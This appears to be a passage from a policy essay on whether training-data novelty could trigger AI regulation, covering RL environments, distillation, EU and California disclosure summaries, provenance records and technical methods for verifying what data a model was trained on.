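At each step, the model answered 32 problems 16 times each, and a program scored every answer for correctness and format. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to:

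advantage = (score − average score for that problem) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An environment is therefore useful only to a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails in it. This means the same files can greatly improve one model without improving another.

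R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Epoch AI reports a rise from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites 15.6% and 71.0%. Much of the difference in the final scores may come from when they were measured, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200 and accuracy jumped. No new dataset was behind that jump, so a regulator looking for one would not have found it.

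The training covered about 208,000 problems, each about 1.6 times on average, and produced 5.3 million attempts at solving them. DeepSeek could have listed the problems in advance, but not the attempts the model learned from, because the model generated those during training.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning also used modest compute, which Epoch AI estimates at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek has since reported that it cost $202,000, about 4% of the $5.6 million it gives for the base model, though dollars do not convert directly into FLOP. OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to o1 fit the same pattern, since Epoch AI believes that spending o1's extra compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

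R1-Zero may have built on reasoning in its base model's training data, because DeepSeek found that the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. To test whether the method depended on this, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version, so the method evidently works without leaked reasoning.

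The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned earlier. In DeepSeek's first experiments, general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully. A mathematics model of similar size did, which suggests that specialised pretraining had prepared it, although DeepSeek did not test this directly. Learning from R1 also improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much more than reinforcement learning on over five million of its own scored attempts. A small developer therefore gains more from access to a strong teacher model than from a reinforcement-learning environment.

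Leading laboratories have no stronger outside model to learn from, and they spend heavily on environments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including an unspecified amount on environments. Models can also build environments. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had models write the tools, tasks and scoring rules. A token count would capture very little of this, because a few pages of code can generate training data for as long as the developer keeps paying for compute.

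### Whose compute counts

Suppose a student takes 10^24 FLOP to train and its teacher took 10^26. The teacher has 500 billion parameters and writes 200 billion tokens for the student, which takes:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student and generation | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
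| The same, if the developer discards nine samples in ten | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student, generation and 0.2% of the teacher (its share of 100 trillion tokens the teacher writes for everyone) | 1.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student, generation and a tenth of the teacher (one of ten students) | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Student, generation and the whole teacher | 1.012 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The model is the same in every row except the third, where the developer is more selective about its data. Counting the compute used to generate data, as the EU does for private data, barely changes the total unless the developer discards most of what it generates. The total depends mainly on how much of the teacher's training compute the rule assigns to the student, and there is no natural way to set that share. Dividing the teacher's compute by tokens written and dividing it by number of students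 give totals that differ by a factor of eight.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total prevents dilution, but it would make s1 a frontier model if Gemini's training exceeded the threshold. It would do the same to any university model fine-tuned on a few hundred answers from a chatbot above the threshold. The total would also grow each time a student became a teacher. Developers usually can't calculate this total, because companies seldom publish their training compute.

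A more basic problem is that a teacher's compute is a poor guide to how much the student gains. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a generator almost nine times larger produced no better text, but a strong teacher made a great difference when students trained on R1's worked solutions. A compute multiplier would measure the gain directly, but calculating it would require training students with and without the teacher for every kind of output.

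The same dispute has arisen over cost. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million drew wide attention as a sign of how cheaply a leading model could be built. Three US security agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from American models.

### What "synthetic" can still mark out

A trigger on any use of synthetic data would have been informative in 2022, but now it would flag almost every developer. In the earlier illustration, 10 of 200 models show a jump in capability. If 190 of the 200 use synthetic data, including all 10 that jump, then 5.3% of the flagged models jump, compared with 5% of all models, so the flag would give a regulator almost no help in identifying them.

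Some developers could not accurately say whether they used synthetic data. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use any to pretrain its base model, but it found many chatbot answers in the web pages it collected. The term also covers data with opposite effects, such as textbooks that raised a model's loss and 1,000 solutions that nearly doubled a mathematics score.

"Outputs of a stronger model" is a better flag. It identifies the kind of data that produces the largest gains per operation. If the teacher has already been tested for dangerous abilities, the results also suggest to a regulator, before training starts, which ones to look for in the student.

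A law that flags models trained by stronger teachers would have to define "stronger", and phi-4 beat its teacher at science and mathematics while knowing far fewer facts. More seriously, the most capable model in the world has no stronger teacher, so its developer would never trigger the flag, however much the model gained from its own scored attempts. It would be more useful for leading developers to report each new subject their environments cover. An environment for breaking into computer networks clearly shows what the model will practise, even if nobody can say in advance how good it will get. The flag would then matter mainly below the compute thresholds, where small developers can acquire strong abilities cheaply.

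### American measures against distillation

The United States is already trying to control who trains on its models' outputs, for reasons of competition as much as safety. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) recounts that Anthropic reported in February that about 24,000 fake accounts had sent Claude 16 million requests, apparently to collect training data. Existing law offers limited help because prosecutors struggle to reach people overseas, and a company suing over trade secrets would have to link its model's outputs to a rival model's abilities. By July the House of Representatives had passed a bill to punish foreign companies with export controls and sanctions, and a White House memorandum had classed unauthorised foreign distillation as a national security threat.

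In September the same three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published an advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, though they acknowledge that the technique itself is legitimate. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected offenders.

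The advisory gives little indication of how much each model gained. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the original R1, so its outputs could only have gone into later versions. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

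So far the practical steps have come mostly from companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not used its trade blacklist, the Entity List, against distillation. Anthropic, meanwhile, had stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and impose Entity List sanctions.

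These measures depend on whether the teacher's owner gave permission, which has little to do with how capable the student becomes. A company that distils its own model, or pays for a licence, gets the same abilities as one that uses fake accounts. A data trigger would have to cover both, and would require the student's developer to report. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but that purchases of other people's chatbot conversations are much harder to control. A developer that buys these conversations might have no reliable way of knowing which model wrote the answers.

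## Recording where training data came from

A provenance record lists the origin of a dataset, any changes made to it and its terms of use. If a company buying chatbot conversations received one from the seller, it could identify the model that generated the conversations. A data trigger would rely on such records, because a regulator can't work out what is new in a training set if the developer doesn't know what went into it.

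### One web page's route into a model

Suppose a university laboratory posts a page explaining how to purify a protein. Common Crawl downloads the page and saves it along with its address, the time of the download and a fingerprint of the content. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated releases, so a developer that records which release it used can find the page years later.

The developer's software then extracts the main text and discards the menus and the footer, which probably contained any licence the page had. The site's instructions to crawlers are in a separate file. The university may later change that file, so the developer needs a copy from the day it collected the page to show what the instructions were.

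The page may exist in ten copies across the web. Deduplication keeps one, and if that copy came from a document-sharing site, the remaining address points to the wrong source. Next, a quality filter gives the page a score, say 0.71 against a cutoff of 0.60. Unless the developer saves the scores and the rejected pages, nobody can later work out what a different cutoff would have let in. Patel and Han's gains came mainly from better extraction and filtering of public text, which would not change a list of sources.

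If a model rewrites a page as questions and answers, the developer can reliably connect the new text to the original only by storing the page's identifier, the model's name and the prompt with the new text. The exact version of the model matters too. As Hausenloy and colleagues point out, developers usually add safety measures after pretraining, so an unreleased version could generate dangerous training data that the public version would refuse to write.

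How much the page counts in training depends on how the data is mixed. A science collection of 100 billion tokens makes up 0.67% of a 15-trillion-token training run if it is used once, and 2.7% if it is used four times. The collection's record is the same in both cases because how often it is used is a setting of the training run.

Finally, the software turns the text into token numbers, joins documents into sequences of equal length and shuffles them. The resulting files contain no addresses or licences. To trace a sequence back to the university, the developer needs an index that links positions in these files to documents.

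These records take little space. At 1,000 tokens a page, 15 trillion tokens come from 15 billion pages. If the address, date, fingerprint, filter score and source label take up 200 bytes per page, the records fill 3 terabytes, compared with about 60 terabytes for the text. Reconstructing the records later is much harder than keeping them, and may be impossible for discarded pages.

### What the documentation tools store

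Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known form of documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The creator of a dataset answers questions about why it exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it and who maintains it. The answers are prose, so a program cannot easily compare two datasheets. Model cards document models in a similar way, but many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face that found cards for only 44.2% of models.

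Croissant, a machine-readable format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, records a dataset's name, version, licence, files and internal structure. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically. The same year, the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards with fields for the source, history and permitted uses of data that passes between businesses. These standards would help a buyer of chatbot conversations only if every earlier seller had filled in the fields.

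Automatic records also copy existing mistakes. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had licence error rates above 50%. A safety regulator cares more about content than licences, but the same people usually fill in both fields, so the content records may be unreliable too.

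SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing software components, comes closest to linking a model with its data. Version 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI models and datasets, so a developer can produce an "AI bill of materials" that lists the datasets a model was trained on. A regulator could compare the lists for two successive models to find which datasets were added. But the lists would not show how heavily the developer weighted each dataset, and a dataset with a new name may contain old text.

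Two other tools, C2PA content credentials and watermarks, label individual items. Content credentials are signed records attached to a media file that state what device or program produced it and how it was edited. They could help a developer separate AI-generated images from photographs. But a file can lose its credentials when someone copies or converts it, so OpenAI also puts watermarks in the content itself.

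OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a model's answer and searches trillions of tokens of training text for long passages that match it word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, and the tool misses paraphrases. It works because the institute publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, which the leading commercial developers do not do for theirs.

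### The European template

All these tools are voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

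The template covers all stages of training. A provider ticks the modalities it used and picks one of three size ranges for each. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The provider also names large public datasets, describes private ones, and lists the top 10% of web domains by content supplied (fewer for small companies). For synthetic data, it names any teacher models on the market and describes the others. The European Commission chose not to ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets.

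A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data the provider used in that modality. For a provider that used 15 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 450 billion tokens. The provider would therefore not have to name a public mathematics collection in its summary if the collection were as big as the 120-billion-token one used to train DeepSeekMath.

A public protein database of 100 billion tokens would also go unnamed if the developer counted it as text. If the developer instead entered protein sequences as a separate modality under "Other", the database would make up all of that modality and the developer would have to name it. The template has no rule on which box to use, and for a novelty trigger that choice could matter more than the size of the database.

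When a company modifies a model that is already on the market, the template's new summary needs to cover only the added data. But a developer that trains a new model from scratch has to describe all its training data, including any it has used before, and readers have to work out which data is new.

### What developers have filed

OpenAI has filed a *Public Summary of Training Content* for each of three successive models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It describes each as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one. The table compares the three summaries, all from 2026.

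| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | December 11, 2025 | April 23, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Date of summary | July 30, 2026 | July 29, 2026 | September 2, 2026 |
| Text tokens | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Hours of video | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Crawling period | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
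| Named teacher models | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |

The three documents are almost word for word the same apart from the models' names and the latest collection dates. A regulator comparing them would learn that OpenAI's video collection passed a million hours and that its teacher models got newer, but not whether the video doubled or grew a hundredfold, how much text the teacher models generated, or whether OpenAI added a large scientific corpus.

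The new starting date for crawling, March 2013, is puzzling because OpenAI did not exist then, and GPTBot, the only crawler it lists, dates from 2023. Someone else may have collected the older material, or the date may be that of the pages rather than the crawl. OpenAI may have added an old archive for GPT-6 Astra or only corrected its description of the data.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is vaguer about teacher models. The template calls for the names of models on the market, but Anthropic lists only kinds of model (speech-to-text, language and vision-language) and adds that some synthetic data came from its own unreleased models. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 as a teacher, without specifying a version, and mentions unnamed internal and third-party models.

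The two companies also seem to classify modalities differently. OpenAI ticks audio and video, and explains that transcripts represent some of this material. Anthropic marks audio as not applicable, although it lists speech-to-text models among its sources of synthetic data. A rule triggered by a developer's first use of audio could therefore treat similar transcripts as audio at one company and text at the other.

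Neither company lists the domains it crawled. OpenAI describes types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic does the same and adds that the sites fall under top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named specific crawled websites, and that most of those using Common Crawl had not said which release they used.

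The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked these training data summaries from the start. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. By early December, the Lab had counted 80 in its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed 46 models that appeared to lack one. For example, it found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and can impose fines.

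The Lab grades each summary on up to 242 points, weighted by importance. Open projects such as Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, get an A for transparency. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. The grading is somewhat stricter than the law, because the Lab treats optional fields as compulsory.

Transparency scores are also a poor guide to whether a training data summary would help a safety regulator. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, the AI Accountability Lab gave the section on synthetic and other data 93% for transparency because OpenAI had filled in most of what the template requires, although it had disclosed no quantities of synthetic data.

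### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 1, 2026. The law covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, with no exemption for small companies or open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must post a summary before releasing a system or a substantial update, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes performance.

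The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their purpose, the kinds and number of data points, any cleaning, the dates of collection and whether the developer used synthetic data. Another topic, the date when the developer first used the datasets, is very close to novelty. If developers gave this date for each dataset, a regulator could immediately pick out the new ones. But OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources and says it began collecting around 2018. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as similarly general.

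xAI sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that California is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

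On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds. According to Popular AI, the judge considered the disclosures probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One appeals judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, so the duty to disclose remained in force and the constitutional questions were still open.

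### The fields a trigger would need

The two laws were written for copyright holders, users and consumers, so they are poorly suited to a novelty trigger. The table compares the information such a trigger would need with what the existing records contain.

| Needed field | EU template | AB 2013 | Dataset records (Croissant, SPDX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the last model | Only for modified versions of a model already on the market | Date of first use | Version of each dataset |
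| Share of training by subject | No, only types of content | No, only kinds and number of data points | Size of each dataset, but not its weight in training |
| Share by modality | One of three size ranges | Kinds of data, but no shares | Format and size of each dataset |
| Synthetic share | No | No, only whether the developer used any | No standard field |
| Teacher models | Names if on the market, otherwise a description | No | Free text at most |
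| Reinforcement-learning environments | No separate field | No | No standard field |

The missing shares are the most serious gap for pretraining data, because a developer can change a model considerably by reweighting sources it already had. For leading models, the lack of a field for environments may matter more. OpenAI uses identical words for all three models to report that professionals helped create data representing "real-world knowledge work". A set of hacking environments could fit the same general description of specially made data.

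These disclosures also come too late for a trigger meant to work before training. The EU summary is due when the model reaches the market, and California's is due when the system becomes available to the public. A trigger that applies before training would need the same fields in the developer's data plan, with corrections afterwards.

### Secrecy, cost and confidential reports

xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. The argument is weak for the broad categories that companies now publish, since rivals could guess most of them. It is much stronger for the exact mix, which can take many experiments to find and which competitors could copy for nothing. A novelty trigger needs the kind of detail for which the secrecy argument is strongest, so a public form is the wrong place for it.

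Developers could report their training data mix to a regulator in confidence. This is already partly possible in Europe, where the AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation from providers since August 2026, according to Yicai. But the Office has to know when to ask, whereas a trigger would need routine reports. Confidential reporting would also leave some of xAI's legal objections unresolved, because the state would still be compelling a company to disclose information. And a regulator that held every leading developer's data mix would be an obvious target for theft.

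The public would lose something as well. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues that large technology companies control what outsiders can learn about their systems and that people need this information to make informed choices. The AI Accountability Lab could show how thin the European summaries are only because providers had to publish them. If all reporting were confidential, outsiders could not tell whether a regulator was accepting equally empty forms. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of data added since the last model and keep the shares, vendors and environments confidential. (Whether the reports are true is a separate problem, which confidentiality makes harder for outsiders to check.)

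The cost of keeping these records depends on which facts the law requires. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises a different California bill, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. It argues that the necessary information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it. This objection is serious when the data includes billions of web pages with unknown owners.

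It applies much less to a novelty report. The developer sets the weight of each source, chooses the teacher models and builds or buys the environments, so it already has most of the answers in its own files. The exception is material whose history was already missing when the developer acquired it, such as resold chatbot conversations. A workable form would have to accept "unknown" for this material and require the developer to report how much of its data is unknown.

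## Checking what a developer says about its data

A confidential report is of little use if the regulator cannot tell whether it is true. Compute leaves some physical evidence that a regulator can check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Governments have made little use of this evidence so far. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves.

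A dataset leaves far fewer traces than compute does. The text of a 15-trillion-token training set takes up about 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives, and 0.1% of it fits on a memory stick. Compute records would not reveal an extra 0.1% of data. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so the extra data would raise it by only 0.1%, much less than the error in any outside estimate. A regulator therefore depends on what the developer lets it see, which may be only the finished model or may include the data, the training records and the building.

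### With the model alone

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, since models tend to predict a text slightly better if they have trained on it. Researchers score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

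Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 (0.5 is chance), except on code from GitHub. They give two main reasons. Developers train on huge datasets and usually pass through them only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Texts outside the training set also overlap heavily with texts inside it. In the biomedical papers they tested, 41% of the seven-word sequences in an average unseen document appeared somewhere in the training data.

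Earlier studies had reported much better results, mostly because they compared old training texts with newer unseen ones. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed the problem in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the training texts with older Wikipedia text that the model had never seen. A leading test still labelled the older text as training data, with an AUC of 0.7, because it was detecting the text's age.

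The five tests take fairly little compute, so a stronger one might have worked much better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this with one of the strongest known methods, which trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and compares the target model's loss with both groups. They trained more than 4,000 models and used 128 reference models per attack. After one pass through a normal amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had 1 billion parameters. Ten passes through the data raised it to 0.797 for a smaller model.

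Even the test's most confident verdicts were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not. Half the texts in that experiment were training texts. If only 1% had been, about 1 in 40 of the texts above the same cutoff would have been a training text. Many verdicts on single texts also changed with the random seed that set the training order. A regulator could not run this test on a frontier model, because it would have to train the reference models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) takes the most realistic case to be an auditor who has one deployed model and cannot train others.

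Rewording the training data makes detection harder still. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased training text may keep its sensitive content but no longer match the original string. A developer that rewrites its data with a model, as many now do, would unintentionally weaken these tests.

### Many documents at once

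A weak signal becomes useful when a regulator can average it over many documents. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores follow a bell curve. Training texts would score about 0.18 standard deviations higher than others on average, which is far too small a gap to judge one document by. But the difference between the averages of two groups of 1,000 independent documents each has a standard error of only about 0.045 standard deviations, so the gap would be about four times the error.

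Maini and colleagues use this idea in dataset inference. The checker needs a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a matching set that the developer cannot have used, such as an author's unpublished drafts. The checker splits both sets in half, runs many membership tests on the first halves, and fits a simple model to find which tests separate the two sets. The checker then applies that model to the second halves and tests whether the average scores differ. With 1,000 texts, the method detected training data from every part of the Pile at p < 0.1 and raised no false alarms. That threshold is lenient, since the checker could wrongly accuse an honest developer up to one time in ten.

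The matching set is the weak point. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that data owners rarely keep one and that slight differences between it and the data being tested cause more false positives. It proposes generating the matching set with a model and correcting for the differences between real and generated text.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that a checker can't fairly accuse a developer without knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the data, and nobody can retrain a frontier model to find out. Even comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts is flawed. Reviewers and bloggers quote the book but not the drafts, so a model could predict the book's text better without having trained on the book itself.

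I think this objection is decisive in court but less so for a regulator, which could treat a positive result as a reason to ask for records. The larger limitation for a data trigger is that the regulator must already have the suspect data. Dataset inference could help a regulator check whether a developer used a known virology collection, but it could not reveal a private archive of laboratory logs.

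### Marked texts

Data owners can make the test much stronger by planting a canary, a random text whose only purpose is to be detectable later. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The checker later ranks all the possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other:

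false positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible canaries

Here k is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. With a billion possible numbers and k set to 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Nobody has to retrain the model to calculate this limit, because the data owner chose the number at random.

A test with a low false positive rate can still miss data that a model was trained on. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted canaries in books and had a partner team train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens that included them. They could not detect canaries repeated 100 times in a book, but 100-token canaries repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Deduplication could also remove so many identical copies, although *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that slightly varied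 copies would survive.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest canaries for particularly dangerous data. These would suit a controlled database whose curators plant them before release, but they cannot work for data already in circulation. A developer that knows about the canaries also has a strong incentive to look for them.

### Traces of a teacher

Distillation leaves a clearer mark than ordinary training data, at least in some conditions. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate for each:

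score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's answers − later version's loss on them

The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source. In controlled tests with four candidates, the method picked the right teacher for all 19 students, and 32 training examples were enough for one small student. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from R1.

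Deciding whether a model had any teacher among the candidates is harder. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers had calibrated the method on other students of the same teacher, but 61% when the teacher was new. In the second case, when they removed the real teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. Many American companies hide their models' full reasoning, so the method may fail on the cases that the American security agencies complain about. It also assumes a single teacher, used in the last stage of training.

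Rawat and colleagues' method requires the probabilities that the student model assigns to each token. For students whose weights are public, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that requires neither the teacher's weights nor the training data.

A teacher model's owner can help by watermarking the model's outputs, which means slightly biasing its choice of words in a pattern that a program can detect. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that students pick up the pattern in fine-tuning, while traces of unmarked text are hard to find in realistic conditions. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detection at p = 10^-5 when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. Strong watermarks can make the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu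 and Robey, 2026) reduces this loss of quality by using a stand-in student to choose the words that will be easiest to detect after training. A regulator could use these methods only if the teacher's owner cooperated.

### With the tokenizer

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, holds information about data proportions that the other tests cannot recover. Most developers build one by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. The tokenizer stores these merges in order. Many companies publish the tokenizers of closed models so customers can estimate their bills.

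Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from that order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pair A appears 12 times per thousand bytes of English and twice per thousand bytes of code, while pair B appears 3 times in English and 8 times in code. If the tokenizer merged B first, B must have been at least as common as A in the whole mixture. With c as the share of code:

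3(1 − c) + 8c ≥ 12(1 − c) + 2c

This gives c ≥ 0.6, so at least 60% of the data was code. Thousands of merges give thousands of such conditions, and a standard optimisation method finds the shares that fit them best.

The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, and about 1.4 points for those trained on five kinds of English text, including books, code and academic papers. Hayase and colleagues then estimated that 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English.

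These figures describe the data used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, were copied from GPT-3.5's. A developer can also add a scientific corpus, or change all of its post-training data, and keep the old tokenizer. The method takes little effort and is useful for checking broad claims about languages and code, but it is poorly suited to finding a small new source.

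### With the data archive

If the developer opens its archive, a regulator can simply read some of it. Suppose the archive holds 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that an undeclared corpus makes up 0.1% of them, or 15 million documents. The chance that a random sample of n documents misses the corpus completely is 0.999^n. For 95% confidence of finding at least one document, that chance must be no more than 5%:

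n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

At two minutes a document, reading the sample would take about 100 hours. A regulator would need a sample of about the same size even if the archive were ten times larger. The check depends more on whether the readers recognise an undeclared document, how long the documents are, and whether the undeclared documents are in the archive at all.

| Undeclared corpus (0.1% of tokens) | Documents needed for 95% confidence |
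|---|---|
| Ordinary documents, always recognised | 2,995 |
| Ordinary documents, one in five not recognised | 3,744 |
| Documents 100 times longer than the rest | About 300,000 |
| Never placed in the archive | No sample is large enough |

The regulator can easily solve the problem of long documents by picking random tokens and reading the documents that contain them. Long documents then come up in proportion to their length, and about 3,000 picks are again enough.

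A larger sample does not help in the last row. If the developer trained on the corpus from a separate disk, none of the corpus is in the archive, and the chance of finding it is zero whether the sample has 3,000 documents or 3 billion. Sampling tests whether the archive matches the developer's description, but not whether the model was trained on that archive.

### With the training records

Training logs could link a model to the data it was trained on, but a developer can forge them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how to construct a plausible training log that omits a document the model was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the possibility that a developer trains on private data first and then continues on the approved dataset.

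*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol designed against both tricks. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change completely if anyone alters it, and on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
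2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a different order.
3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms the starting parameters, which rules out a secret earlier round of training.
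5. For each segment between two checkpoints, the auditor takes about 1% of the documents and measures the model's loss on them before and after.
6. The auditor looks for segments in which the parameters moved unusually far or the loss on held-out text jumped.
7. The auditor re-runs the suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and checks that the resulting parameters nearly match the developer's. They never match exactly, because of small variations in the hardware.

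In a version that reveals less, the developer would commit to the hashes first and hand over only the documents that the auditor selects.

The fifth step works because a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

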